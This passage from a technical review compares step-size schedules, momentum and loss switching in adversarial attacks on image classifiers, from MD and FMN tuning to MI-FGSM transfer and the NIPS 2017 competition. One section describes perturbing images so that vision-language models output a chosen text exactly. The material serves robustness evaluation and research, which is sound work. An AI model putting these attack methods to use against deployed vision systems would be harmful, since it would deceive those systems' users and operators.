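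The CW loss contains two class-score terms, and if one has a much larger gradient than the other, it alone determines the sign of nearly every pixel's step. To address this imbalance, the MD attack follows only one term for the first half of the run and the full loss for the second half. On the next restart, it begins with the other term.

Its step falls along a cosine curve from 2ε to zero during the first half, jumps back to 2ε when the loss changes, and falls to zero again:

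- iterations 1 to 49: α_t = ε · (1 + cos(π(t − 1)/50))
- iterations 50 to 99: α_t = ε · (1 + cos(π(t − 50)/50))

The attack uses the first half of its iterations to look for a good starting point, and the second half to search from there with the loss that measures success. The step size has to increase again at the switch because by iteration 49 it is below 0.01ε, which is too small to move the image to another part of the box under the new loss.

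GAMA-PGD adds a term to the CW loss that rewards any change in the model's output relative to the clean image. This term starts with 50 times the weight of the CW loss, so at first the attack mainly moves away from the original output in whatever direction is easiest. The weight falls linearly to zero over the first 25 iterations, after which the attack uses only the CW loss. The step size is 2ε until iteration 60, then 0.2ε until iteration 85, and 0.02ε after that.

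| Iteration | MD step | GAMA-PGD step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2ε | 2ε |
| 25 | 1.06ε | 2ε |
| 49 | 0.01ε | 2ε |
| 50 | 2ε | 2ε |
| 60 | 1.81ε | 0.2ε |
| 75 | ε | 0.2ε |
| 85 | 0.41ε | 0.02ε |
| 99 | 0.002ε | 0.02ε |

MD changes the loss and the step size together, whereas GAMA-PGD reaches its final loss 35 iterations before the first step drop. This leaves time to explore with large steps before refinement starts. After the second drop, a pixel can move by at most 0.3ε in the rest of the run, so the attack has to be in the right region by then.

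### Is it the schedule or the change of loss?

Because MD and GAMA-PGD each introduced a new loss and a new schedule, their results alone do not show whether the loss or the schedule made them strong. Antoniou and colleagues suspected that switching losses was the main cause. They tested this with ordinary PGD, using cross-entropy for the first third of the run, the CW loss for the second and DLR for the last. Each stage starts where the previous one ended. The attack uses sign steps without momentum, starts from the clean image and keeps the best point it finds.

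They ran this attack with a constant step of ε/4, with GAMA-PGD's step drops, and with a version of MD's cosine schedule that restarts each time the loss function changes. They report the constant-step results separately, but all three runs use the same sequence of losses, so any differences come from the schedule alone. The table gives robust accuracy at ε = 8/255, with means calculated from their figures for 15 defended CIFAR-10 models. The TRADES model had a slightly smaller budget of 0.031.

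| Attack | Schedule | Mean | Engstrom2019 | Carmon2019 | Zhang2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW loss only | Constant ε/4 | 56.95% | 52.59% | 60.86% | 60.40% |
| Three losses | Constant ε/4 | 55.76% | 50.27% | 59.97% | 59.69% |
| Three losses | GAMA-PGD drops | 55.63% | 49.88% | 59.78% | 59.62% |
| Three losses | MD cosine | 55.61% | 49.87% | 59.72% | 59.58% |
| GAMA-PGD | Its own drops | 55.76% | 50.05% | 59.84% | 60.72% |
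| MD | Its own cosine | 55.73% | 50.34% | 59.83% | 59.73% |

Both decaying schedules beat the constant step on all 15 models, but the benefit was small. The cosine schedule lowered robust accuracy by an average of 0.15 points more than the constant step did, or about 15 of the 10,000 test images, and by 0.40 points more at most. Moving from the CW loss alone to three losses, without changing the step, lowered it by 1.19 points. With a constant step, the three-loss attack already matched GAMA-PGD on average and came within 0.04 points of MD.

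The shape of the decay mattered even less. The cosine schedule did better than the drops on 12 models and worse on three, but the two never differed by more than 0.06 points. With five restarts from random corners of the box, their means were 55.52 and 55.53 percent.

This near tie also bears on whether the step needs to grow again when the loss changes. In the three-loss attack, GAMA-PGD's drops do not coincide with the loss changes, and the step never exceeds 0.2ε under the last loss. This barely weakened the attack. But the last change is from CW to DLR, which are so similar that switching between them did not help in other runs. The more important change, from cross-entropy to CW, comes while the step is still 2ε under both schedules. A stricter test would shrink the step to almost nothing before that change and keep it there afterward.

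A further experiment helps explain why changing the loss works. Antoniou and colleagues compared 100 iterations that switch from cross-entropy to CW halfway with two separate 50-iteration runs, one per loss, each starting from the clean image. They counted an image as broken if either run succeeded. Mean robust accuracy was 56.95 percent for 100 iterations with the CW loss alone, 56.08 percent for the separate runs, and 55.80 percent for the continuous run. About three quarters of the gain over CW alone therefore comes from trying two losses, and the rest from starting the second where the first ended.

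Starting with cross-entropy and finishing with CW or DLR also worked better than the reverse order on every model. With a single loss, the distance between successive iterates shrank during the run. When the loss changed, that distance rose suddenly, even though the step size was constant. A new loss changes the direction of some gradients, so it can move pixels that the old loss kept at their limits.

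Using AutoAttack's official code, the same study exactly reproduced Croce and Hein's single-run Auto-PGD figure of 61.74 percent on Carmon2019. The much higher 2025 figure therefore looks even more like a set-up error.

### Warm restarts with Nesterov momentum

MD raises its step once during a run, while the attack in *Adversarial examples attack based on random warm restart mechanism* (Li, 2021) raises it repeatedly. The attack divides the run into cycles, the first very short and each later one longer by a constant factor. Within each cycle, the step falls from its maximum to its minimum along a cosine curve. Each new cycle starts from the last cycle's perturbed image plus some random noise. The restart is "warm" because it keeps this progress, whereas an ordinary restart returns to the neighbourhood of the clean image. Restarting is meant to let the attack leave a poor local maximum that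 it settled on during the small steps at the end of a cycle.

The attack also uses a form of Nesterov momentum. Ordinary momentum adds the gradient at the current point to the accumulated motion. Nesterov's version takes the gradient at the point to which that motion is about to carry the iterate, so it can correct an overshoot earlier. Li rearranges the formula to need only gradients at points the attack actually visits. With the signs arranged for raising the loss, the update is

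x ← P(x + (1 + μ) · α · sign(∇L(x)) + μ² · g)

where g is the accumulated gradient, μ is the decay factor, and α is the current step size. The attack divides each gradient by its L1 norm before adding it to g, and it resets g to zero at the start of each cycle.

As written, this momentum contributes little to the update. After the division, the absolute values of a gradient's entries sum to 1, so they average about 0.0003 on CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 pixel values per image. With a budget of 8/255, a sign step of ε/5 moves every pixel by 0.006, about twenty times that average. For most of a cycle, the update is close to a plain sign step enlarged by a factor of 1 + μ. The accumulated gradient can dominate only near the end of a cycle, if the cosine curve brings the step size close to zero.

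Li tested the attack on 13 defended CIFAR-10 models with 1,000 images and ε = 8/255. Its average success rate was 46.3 percent, compared with 42.4 percent for PGD and 36.4 percent for I-FGSM, the iterative form of FGSM, which takes repeated small sign steps. The paper reports gains of 9.27 and 27.19 percent, which are relative; the absolute gains are 3.9 and 9.9 percentage points.

The experiments do not separate the effect of the schedule from that of the momentum. They include no run with only warm restarts or only the modified momentum, and no comparison with MI-FGSM or Auto-PGD. Nearly half of the total gain over PGD came from two defences, feature scattering and MMC, where success rose by about 12 points each. In Croce and Hein's tests on feature scattering, large steps helped and momentum hurt, so the gain there more likely came from repeatedly returning to large steps than from the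 momentum.

On undefended networks, the attack also beat PGD. With ε = 0.05, it fooled a ResNet-18 on 94.1 percent of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 89.2 percent for PGD. But the PGD baseline was weak. Its five steps of ε/5 add up to exactly ε, so a pixel that moved the wrong way even once had no spare steps to make up the lost distance. Li describes the attack as more transferable, but every test was white-box and none measured transfer to another model.

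### Steps that add up to the budget

A total movement of one budget is a handicap for an attack that aims only to succeed. It can be an advantage if the aim is to change the image as little as possible. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *PGD-Imp*, impose this limit deliberately by scaling the schedule so that its steps sum to ε:

α_t = ε · η_t / (η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T)

The numbers η₁ to η_T set the shape of the schedule, for example a straight line or a cosine curve, and the division sets its scale. Even a pixel that moves in the same direction at every step only just reaches its limit, so the attack needs no projection.

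The second part of PGD-Imp is early stopping. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the algorithm rounds the perturbed image after each step. Once the rounded image differs from the original, the attack starts checking the model's prediction and stops at the first wrong one. With a budget of eight colour levels, 100 steps and a linearly rising schedule, the first step is less than 0.002 of a level and the last is about 0.16.

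Li and colleagues compared five schedules on an undefended ResNet-50, keeping the loss, budget and early stopping the same. The attack succeeded on every image with all five, so the comparison is only about the size of the change, measured here by its L2 norm:

| Schedule | Average L2 norm of the change |
|---|---|
| Linear, rising from zero | 0.89 |
| Cosine, rising from zero | 0.90 |
| Constant | 0.96 |
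| Cosine, falling to zero | 1.03 |
| Linear, falling to zero | 1.03 |

The order is the opposite of what MD and GAMA-PGD would suggest, because the attack stops at its first success, and the step size at that moment determines how far it overshoots the model's decision boundary. On average, these runs stopped after 32 to 42 of their 100 iterations, when a rising schedule was still taking small steps and a falling schedule had not yet reached its small steps.

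A separate test with a budget of two colour levels measured the effects of the schedule and early stopping. Plain PGD with 100 iterations changed the image by 2.44 on average. The schedule alone reduced this to 1.75, early stopping alone to 1.60, and the two together to 0.86. Success stayed at 99.9 percent or higher in all four cases. Plain PGD changes the image more because it keeps raising the loss after the model has made a mistake, so it tends to use the whole budget.

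An attack that only has to succeed within the budget gains nothing by leaving some of it unused, but it does benefit from being able to change direction. Over 100 iterations, a constant step of ε/4 lets each pixel travel a total distance of 25ε, and MD's schedule allows about 100ε. PGD-Imp allows only ε, so a pixel can reach its limit only if its gradient never changes sign. On defended models, where strong attacks leave most pixels at their limits, this restriction would probably rule out many of the perturbations that work. The 2024 experiments do not test this, because all four target models were standard networks on which nearly any iterative attack succeeds. Minimum-norm attacks seek a small perturbation more directly by adjusting the budget itself during the run, and some of them also use cosine annealing.

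### Late oscillation on vision-language models

*Attention Hijacking* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) found a clearer benefit from shrinking the step on a harder target. The study optimised image perturbations against vision-language models, which answer text questions about images. A run counted as successful only if the model's output matched a chosen text character for character. This target is much narrower than in attacks that accept any wrong class, so a small overshoot can undo a success.

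Loss curves for five samples compare fixed-step PGD, a fixed-step attack with momentum, and a version with a shrinking step. Both fixed-step attacks lowered the loss normally at first. After 100 to 200 steps, their losses began to swing widely and the attacks alternated between success and failure, while the runs with a shrinking step settled.

In the main experiments, the budget ε was 16/255. The step size started at ε/16 or ε/8, depending on the model, and shrank by a factor of ten every 100 iterations over a 300-iteration run. The attack kept its momentum update throughout. Both starting step sizes were already smaller than the ε/4 common in image classification, which suggests that a small constant step size does not prevent late oscillation on this kind of target.

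Five curves are too few to show how often the oscillation occurs. A test on one model, InternVL-2.5, gives some further support. With the loss and the rest of the attack unchanged, the success rate on the original question was 100 percent with the shrinking step and 90 percent without it. Such a gap can depend partly on which iterate the attack returns. Antoniou and colleagues' code keeps the best point of the run, so a late swing cannot undo an earlier success. If an attack returns its last point instead, its result depends on where the swing ends.

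Wang and colleagues also point to an earlier attack on such models that stayed stable by using Adam. They attribute this to Adam adjusting each pixel's step separately, which fits the DeepMind team's experience with classifiers in 2019. They consider a shrinking step the simpler fix for the same problem.

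## The fast minimum-norm attack: searching over schedules and optimisers

A fixed-budget attack either finds an adversarial example within ε or fails. A minimum-norm attack returns the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation it found for each image. A single run therefore gives robust accuracy at every budget ε, as the share of images for which the smallest perturbation found is larger than ε.

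*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduced the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN). It works for the L2 and L∞ norms, as well as L0, which counts the changed values, and L1, which adds up the sizes of the changes.

### Two steps in each iteration

FMN lowers the logit loss L, which is the CW loss with its sign reversed. L is positive while the model is right, zero at the decision boundary and negative once the model is wrong.

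Each iteration first sets the allowed radius ε, according to what the attack has found so far:

- If it has found no adversarial example yet, ε = ‖δ‖ₚ + L/‖∇L‖_q. The second term estimates the remaining distance to the boundary, assuming the loss falls in a straight line. For the L∞ norm, ‖∇L‖_q is the sum of the absolute gradient entries.
- If an earlier point fooled the model but the current one does not, the radius grows to ε · (1 + γ).
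- If the current point fools the model, the radius shrinks to ε · (1 − γ), or to the size of the best perturbation so far if that is smaller.

The attack then moves the perturbation against the gradient and projects it onto the new radius and the valid pixel range:

δ ← P(δ − α · ∇L/‖∇L‖₂)

Cosine annealing lowers both γ and α over the run.

### Why the step has to shrink

Once FMN has crossed the boundary, the radius shrinks until the model classifies the perturbed image correctly again, then grows until the model misclassifies it. Pintor and colleagues explain that this oscillation lets the perturbed image move along the boundary towards the place closest to the original image. Large changes in the radius help early on but leave an error at the end. If γ stayed at 0.05, a common starting value, the radius would still change by 5 percent at the last iteration, which is 0.4 of a colour level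 at a distance of 8/255.

Overshoot doesn't harm a fixed-budget attack if the attack lands anywhere in the adversarial region within the budget. FMN, however, must find the nearest adversarial point after crossing the boundary, even on an undefended network, and any remaining error adds directly to the reported distance.

Unlike PGD-Imp, which did best with a rising schedule, FMN continues after its first success, so it can start with large steps and refine the result with small ones.

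### The first search, in 2023

*Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (Floris, Mura and colleagues, 2023) tuned the loss, the optimiser and the schedule for α, but left the radius step unchanged. The search covered the logit loss and cross-entropy, gradient descent and Adam, and four schedules: cosine annealing, cosine annealing with warm restarts, step drops, and "reduce on plateau", which multiplies the step by a fixed factor when the loss stops improving.

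They tuned each combination on CIFAR-10 images for nine defended models, using L∞ perturbations. The table gives mean robust accuracy at ε = 8/255:

| Schedule | Gradient descent, logit loss | Adam, logit loss | Gradient descent, cross-entropy | Adam, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine annealing | 67% | 66% | 90% | 95% |
| Cosine with warm restarts | 68% | 67% | 92% | 96% |
| Step drops | 68% | 67% | 86% | 83% |
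| Reduce on plateau | 67% | 64% | 90% | 96% |

With gradient descent and the logit loss, the schedule hardly mattered: the best and worst schedules differed by 1.3 percentage points before rounding. The tuning set had 100 images, but every individual result is a multiple of two percentage points, which suggests that each was computed on only 50 images. If so, 1.3 points is a difference of six outcomes out of 450.

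Adam with the plateau rule did best under the logit loss, 2.7 points ahead of Adam with cosine annealing, but was among the worst combinations under cross-entropy. A schedule's rank in this search therefore depends on the loss and the optimiser.

The large gap between the losses probably comes from this version of the attack. On some models, cross-entropy FMN did not break a single image, although AutoAttack reduces their accuracy to 71 percent or less. One possible cause is the initial radius estimate, which assumes that the loss reaches zero at the decision boundary. This is true of the logit loss but not of cross-entropy.

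### HO-FMN: a wider search with fewer schedules

Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) dropped that radius estimate in *HO-FMN* and started with no limit on the radius. For L∞ attacks, they also replaced the scaled gradient with its sign. They searched over three losses (logit, cross-entropy and DLR) and three optimisers: gradient descent with optional momentum, Adam, and AdaMax, a variant of Adam that scales steps by the largest recent gradient. They kept only two schedules, cosine annealing and the plateau rule.

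PyTorch's plateau rule cuts the step size for every image in a batch when the average loss stalls. Mura and colleagues gave each image its own step size. If an image's loss fails to improve for a set number of iterations (2, 5 or 10), their rule multiplies that image's step size by a factor between 0.1 and 0.5. Like Auto-PGD, this adapts the schedule to each image, but it can cut the step size at any iteration instead of only at fixed checkpoints.

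In this attack, the rule may cut the step too early. The radius shrinks after every success, so the loss hovers around zero near the boundary even while the point is still moving along it towards a better position.

Mura and colleagues ran Adam and AdaMax without a schedule because both already adjust the step internally. This reduced the search from 18 combinations to 12 but removed Adam with the plateau rule, the best pairing of 2023.

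The internal adjustment has little effect here because the published algorithm gives the optimiser only the sign of the gradient. Every nonzero entry is 1 or −1, so there are almost no differences in size to correct for. Adam and AdaMax reduce to nearly the same update, a fixed step multiplied by a running average of recent signs. If a pixel's sign keeps alternating, its steps get smaller but do not shrink to zero.

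### How the search works and what it costs

For each combination, Mura and colleagues searched for the numerical settings that give the smallest median perturbation, including the starting step, the momentum and the weight decay, which pulls the perturbation back towards zero. They used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next settings to try. They spread the first eight of 32 trials over the whole range of settings, then chose the other 24 using the model's predictions and their uncertainty.

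Each trial runs FMN for 200 steps on 128 images. One run took about 7.5 seconds, and the full search for one combination took about 263 seconds, only 23 of which were spent choosing settings. At that rate, searching all 12 combinations for one model would take about 53 minutes.

The tuned attack took about five seconds on a batch of 128 images and found a median perturbation of 0.053. Auto-PGD, repeated at five budgets to find the smallest that worked, took 18 to 20 seconds and found a median of 0.054. These times exclude the tuning.

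### Results on the 12 robust models

Mura and colleagues tested the tuned attacks on 1,000 new images per dataset. The table shows robust accuracy for the combination that ranked first in tuning, with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 (M1 to M9) and 4/255 on ImageNet (M10 to M12). Default FMN uses gradient descent without momentum, cosine annealing and the logit loss. The Auto-PGD column gives the better result from its cross-entropy and DLR versions.

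| Model | Combination ranked first | Default FMN | Tuned FMN | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1, WideResNet-70-16 | Gradient descent, plateau, DLR | 74.4% | 72.4% | 71.8% |
| M2, WideResNet-28-10 | Gradient descent, cosine, DLR | 71.6% | 68.8% | 68.7% |
| M3, WideResNet-70-16 | Adam, DLR | 70.4% | 68.3% | 68.4% |
| M4, WideResNet-106-16 | Adam, DLR | 68.0% | 66.1% | 66.1% |
| M5, WideResNet-28-10 | Gradient descent, cosine, DLR | 67.9% | 65.2% | 65.6% |
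| M6, WideResNet-70-16 | Gradient descent, cosine, DLR | 66.4% | 63.3% | 63.1% |
| M7, ResNet-152 | Gradient descent, cosine, DLR | 67.2% | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| M8, WideResNet-28-10 | Gradient descent, cosine, DLR | 63.9% | 61.8% | 61.6% |
| M9, ResNet-18 | Gradient descent, cosine, DLR | 63.5% | 59.6% | 61.0% |
| M10, Swin-L | Gradient descent, cosine, logit | 61.9% | 59.7% | 60.8% |
| M11, ConvNeXt-L | AdaMax, DLR | 61.9% | 60.0% | 60.5% |
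| M12, ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem | Gradient descent, cosine, logit | 61.4% | 58.8% | 59.4% |

Tuning strengthened FMN on every model, by 1.9 to 3.9 points (2.6 on average). Gradient descent with cosine annealing ranked first on eight of the 12 models, and with the DLR loss it reached the top three on all nine CIFAR-10 models.

The lead over Auto-PGD is less secure. Mura and colleagues report beating it on seven of nine CIFAR-10 models, but that count uses whichever of three tuned attacks did best on the test images. The attack that ranked first in tuning beat Auto-PGD on four models, tied on one and lost on four. It also beat Auto-PGD on all three ImageNet models.

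No single combination of settings was best everywhere. For gradient descent with cosine annealing and DLR, the tuned starting step on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.03 to 0.30 across models, and momentum from 0.07 to 0.73. Several combinations gave nearly equal results, so the attack may tolerate a wide range of settings rather than need different ones for each model. The published comparisons do not test one model's settings on the others, which would help settle the question.

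### How much of the gain comes from the schedule?

The loss, optimiser, schedule and step size all changed together, so the overall gain does not measure the effect of the schedule. Some individual results allow narrower comparisons.

On five models, the default combination of gradient descent, cosine annealing and logit loss reached the top three once tuned. Tuning it lowered robust accuracy by 1.9 points on M4, 3.1 on M7, 2.6 on M9, 2.2 on M10 and 2.6 on M12. The average is 2.5 points, almost the full gain across the 12 models. The schedule and loss did not change, so the improvement must come from the numerical settings and perhaps from the switch to sign steps. On M9, the tuned momentum was zero, so momentum cannot explain the gain there. The default combination may work better on these five models than on the others, since it had to reach the top three to appear in the results.

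Three other models allow a comparison of the two schedules with the same optimiser and loss, gradient descent with DLR:

| Model | Median perturbation, cosine | Median perturbation, plateau | Robust accuracy, cosine | Robust accuracy, plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.0484 | 0.0481 | 71.7% | 72.4% |
| M2 | 0.0480 | 0.0488 | 68.8% | 69.3% |
| M8 | 0.0455 | 0.0466 | 61.8% | 62.4% |

Cosine annealing gave the lower robust accuracy on all three, by 0.5 to 0.7 points, or five to seven images in 1,000, although the plateau rule had looked better on M1 in tuning. Each schedule ran with its own step size and momentum, so these differences may not come from the schedule.

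The runs without a schedule raise a further doubt. In those runs, Adam or AdaMax reached the top three on all 12 models, and the better of the two had a median perturbation within 2 percent of the best on every CIFAR-10 model. On M4, where Adam ranked first, a pixel whose gradient alternates in sign would still move by about five colour levels per iteration before projection at the end of the run, compared with a typical perturbation of about 13 levels on that model.

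One step size still shrank in these runs, because the radius factor γ followed a cosine curve in every configuration. As the radius settles, projection limits how far the perturbation can swing. The results suggest that FMN doesn't need to anneal α when γ is annealed, but no run kept both constant. No test in the FMN searches was as controlled as Antoniou and colleagues' fixed-budget comparison, which changed only the schedule.

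### AttackBench: comparing attacks at an equal query budget

Comparing attacks by iteration count can be unfair, because some run the model several times per iteration. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) instead counted queries, with each forward or backward pass as one query. Every attack had 2,000 queries per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary steps of one forward and one backward pass each. After that, the benchmark returned zero gradients so that the attack could make no further progress.

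The benchmark keeps the best adversarial example from each run, even if the attack's own code would return a later, worse one. Fixed-budget attacks run at ten budgets, sharing the same 2,000 queries, to find the smallest budget that works for each image.

Cinà and colleagues score each attack by its optimality, which compares its curve of robust accuracy against ε with the best curve known:

optimality = (A₀ − A) / (A₀ − A*)

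A is the area under the attack's curve, A* is the area when using the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found for each image, and A₀ is the area for an attack that never succeeds. A score of 100 percent means that no other tested attack found a smaller perturbation for any image, although an untested one might.

One benchmark ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks with default settings on five CIFAR-10 models, and a smaller selection on four ImageNet models. For L∞ perturbations, a targeted form of Auto-PGD came first on both datasets, scoring 97.6 percent on CIFAR-10 and 99.2 percent on ImageNet. FMN came third on ImageNet but missed the top five on CIFAR-10.

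Every attack that ranked first under any norm varied its step size. Cinà and colleagues conclude that reducing the step during the run helps, and they note that the best attacks only occasionally use momentum or Adam. The rankings are only weak evidence for this, because the attacks differ in many other ways. I-FGSM, also called BIM, keeps its step size constant within each run, yet it scored 94.6 percent on CIFAR-10 and 98 percent on ImageNet, where it beat ordinary Auto-PGD by one point.

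The L2 results also give no sign that annealing the radius factor greatly improves FMN. Pintor and colleagues added annealing to damp the oscillation, but DDN, the older attack on which FMN builds, does not anneal the factor and scored 92.9 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.8 percent for FMN. This does not show that annealing hurts, because the two attacks also use different losses and projections.

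Differences between implementations were often much larger. On an undefended CIFAR-10 model with L2 perturbations, FMN scored 97.6 percent in its original code and 66.2 percent in Foolbox, a public attack library. On ImageNet with L∞ perturbations, Auto-PGD scored 97 percent in one library and 39.1 percent in its original code. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the two Auto-PGD versions used different default losses, DLR and cross-entropy. An evaluator who compares schedules across libraries could mistake such a gap for an effect of the schedule.

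### Combining attacks in 2026

By July 2026, work on minimum-norm evaluation had moved from tuning one attack to dividing queries among several. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built combinations of attacks for total budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Their algorithm repeatedly gives queries to whichever attack raises the combined optimality most per added query. They chose the combinations using 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others.

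FMN's share of the queries in these combinations is modest. For L∞ perturbations, it receives 800 of the 4,000 queries in the smallest budget and 1,000 of the 12,000 in the largest. It receives at most 300 for L0 and L1, and none for L2.

A new attack, APGDmin, receives most of the L∞ queries (3,200 of the 4,000 and 7,500 of the 12,000). It combines the two kinds of schedule. Its step halves at checkpoints, as in Auto-PGD, while its radius grows and shrinks, as in FMN, at a rate that follows a cosine curve. The step also scales with the radius, so it shrinks as the attack approaches a small perturbation.

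Scionis and colleagues ran each attack for 500 steps and recorded its progress along the way. For L1, the main FMN run receives 100 queries, which covers only the first 50 steps. By then, a cosine schedule that falls to zero over 500 steps would have barely reduced the step size, leaving it at about 98 percent of its starting value. In this combination of attacks, FMN provides a quick early search, and the others do most of the refinement.

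With 12,000 queries, the combinations matched or exceeded AutoAttack's optimality on 10 of the 13 test models for L∞, 12 for L2 and all 13 for L1. At the single budgets that AutoAttack normally uses, the L∞ combination matched or beat AutoAttack on only five models, and it left robust accuracy 0.2 points higher on average than AutoAttack did. AutoAttack also used fewer queries there, averaging at most 6,691 per image on any of these models.

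The combinations contain only gradient-based attacks, so gradient masking could still distort their results. Scionis and colleagues ran the existing attacks almost entirely with default settings, so their results do not show whether a tuned FMN should get a larger share of the queries, or how APGDmin would perform with a constant step.

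## MI-FGSM: momentum for attacks that transfer to other models

The comparisons so far tested each attack on the model whose gradients it used. An attacker who cannot see the target's gradients has to compute the perturbation on a surrogate model and hope that it also fools the target. This often works because models trained for the same task learn similar decision boundaries. However, researchers knew by 2017 that iterative attacks beat one-step attacks on the surrogate but usually did worse on other models.

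*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) added momentum to I-FGSM to remove this trade-off. The resulting attack is the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM).

### The algorithm

MI-FGSM starts from the clean image x, with an accumulated gradient g of zero. It divides the budget equally among its T iterations, so the step size is α = ε/T. Each iteration makes two updates:

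g ← μ · g + ∇L(x) / ‖∇L(x)‖₁

x ← x + α · sign(g)

Dividing by the L1 norm gives every new gradient the same total size.

I-FGSM doesn't need this normalisation, because the sign discards the gradient's size. MI-FGSM adds gradients together before it takes the sign, so their relative sizes matter, and Dong and colleagues noticed that these vary a great deal between iterations. This can happen with cross-entropy loss because its gradient contains a factor of roughly 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for the correct class. If p falls from 99 percent to 1 percent during the attack, that factor grows from 0.01 to 0.99, and the later gradients could far outweigh the earlier ones. The L1 norm is not essential, since other norms would also put the gradients on a common scale.

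The decay factor μ sets how quickly old gradients lose weight. With μ = 0, the attack is I-FGSM. With μ = 1, the usual setting, g is the sum of all the normalised gradients so far, so the first gradient counts as much as the latest. In the earlier one-dimensional example, momentum with μ = 0.5 had no effect because every gradient had the same size. In an image, the size of a pixel's gradient entry changes between iterations, so a large old entry can outweigh a small new one even when μ is below 1.

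The step sizes add up to exactly the budget ε, as in PGD-Imp, so if one step out of ten goes in the opposite direction to the rest, the pixel ends at 0.8ε. An attack whose steps keep changing sign therefore produces a smaller perturbation.

### The original experiment

Dong and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet images that all their test models classified correctly. They set ε to 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale and ran I-FGSM and MI-FGSM for ten iterations, with μ = 1 for MI-FGSM, and FGSM for its usual single step. The table gives attack success rates with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The last three models in the table were trained with ensemble adversarial training, a defence that adds to the training data perturbed images computed on several other models.

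| Judged model | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (the surrogate) | 72.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Inception-v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Inception-v3, defended (ens3) | 11.3% | 7.5% | 15.1% |
| Inception-v3, defended (ens4) | 10.9% | 6.4% | 15.2% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, defended | 4.8% | 4.1% | 7.8% |

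I-FGSM fooled the surrogate on every image, so momentum could not raise the success rate there. With the other three undefended networks as surrogates, momentum changed the white-box success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. These results cannot show whether momentum makes a better optimiser, because both attacks had success rates at or near 100%.

MI-FGSM transferred to other models much more often than FGSM or I-FGSM. Across all 12 pairs of undefended networks, its success rate averaged 52.4 percent, compared with 28.6 percent for FGSM and 24.2 percent for I-FGSM. The trade-off that motivated the work appeared on most pairs, but I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM on two of the 12.

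Three of the four undefended networks belong to the Inception family. Attacks crafted on Inception-v3 transferred least well to ResNet-152, the only one outside that family. The defended models resisted all three attacks. MI-FGSM had an average success rate of 17.0 percent against them, compared with 10.6 percent for FGSM and 7.0 percent for I-FGSM.

### The decay factor and the number of iterations

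Dong and colleagues also varied μ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. On each of the three other undefended models, the attack's success rate rose to a peak near μ = 1 and then fell.

Towards either end of this curve, MI-FGSM behaves more like an attack that transfers poorly. At μ = 0, it is I-FGSM. When μ is above 1, older gradients have more weight than newer ones. At μ = 2, by the tenth iteration, the first gradient has 512 times the weight of the newest one, and slightly more than the other nine combined. Most pixels then keep moving in the direction of their first step, so the result is close to FGSM.

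A second sweep varied the number of iterations from one to ten. With one iteration, all three attacks are identical. As the number grew, I-FGSM's success on other models gradually declined, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. Because α = ε/T, runs with more iterations also used smaller steps, so the sweep does not separate the effect of iteration count from that of step size. It also does not show what happens beyond ten iterations.

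In a third test, the step size stayed at one colour level and the number of iterations grew with the perturbation budget ε, up to ε = 40. MI-FGSM's success rate on ResNet-152 rose faster with ε than the other attacks' did, so it needed a smaller perturbation to reach the same success rate.

### Attacking several models at once

An attacker with more than one surrogate can look for a perturbation that fools them all. Dong and colleagues did this by averaging the models' logits, the class scores before they become probabilities, and computing one loss from the average. Averaging the probabilities or the losses instead gave lower transfer rates for every attack they tried.

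They held out each of the four undefended networks in turn and attacked the other three together. Average success on the held-out network was 40.1 percent for FGSM, 57.8 percent for I-FGSM and 78.8 percent for MI-FGSM. Using three surrogates instead of one more than doubled I-FGSM's average, and momentum added 21 points.

The defended models were also more vulnerable to this approach. When each of the three was held out in turn, MI-FGSM with six surrogates and 20 iterations fooled them on 37.6, 40.3 and 23.3 percent of images, about twice I-FGSM's rates. The surrogates included the other two defended models, which probably helped.

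### The NIPS 2017 competition

Google Brain organised a competition that year at NIPS, a machine-learning conference, to test attacks against defences that the attackers had never seen. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules and results. Each team submitted a program, which the organisers ran on 5,000 secret images with a budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 colour levels. The program could not query the defences and had 500 seconds for every 100 images. Its score was its success rate over all images and defences.

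Dong's team won both attack tracks. The non-targeted track, where any wrong class counted as a success, had 91 entries. The targeted track, where the attack had to produce a chosen class, had 65.

| Entry | Non-targeted score | Non-targeted score against the hardest defence | Targeted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner, with momentum | 78.2% | 13.6% | 40.2% |
| Runner-up | 77.7% | 34.1% | 36.9% |
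| Best baseline | 34.6% | 1.7% | 20.0% |

The result is weaker evidence for momentum than it may seem, because the runner-up in both tracks, Sangxia Huang, published a method with no momentum term. It takes sign steps against an ensemble of models and, in the non-targeted version, randomly distorts the image before each gradient calculation. The step sizes follow a preset sequence. Huang chose this sequence, and the models to include at each iteration, by trial and error. In the non-targeted track, Huang's entry came within half a point of the winner and did far better than the winner against the hardest defence. The winner's ensemble of eight models probably contributed much of its score.

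The targeted win is weak evidence about transfer, because the team saw no transfer in its targeted attacks and so aimed directly at several widely used models that the defences were likely to contain. The team also replaced the sign step. Its program divided each gradient by its standard deviation and rounded the accumulated gradient to a whole number between −2 and 2, so a pixel could stay unchanged or change by one or two steps.

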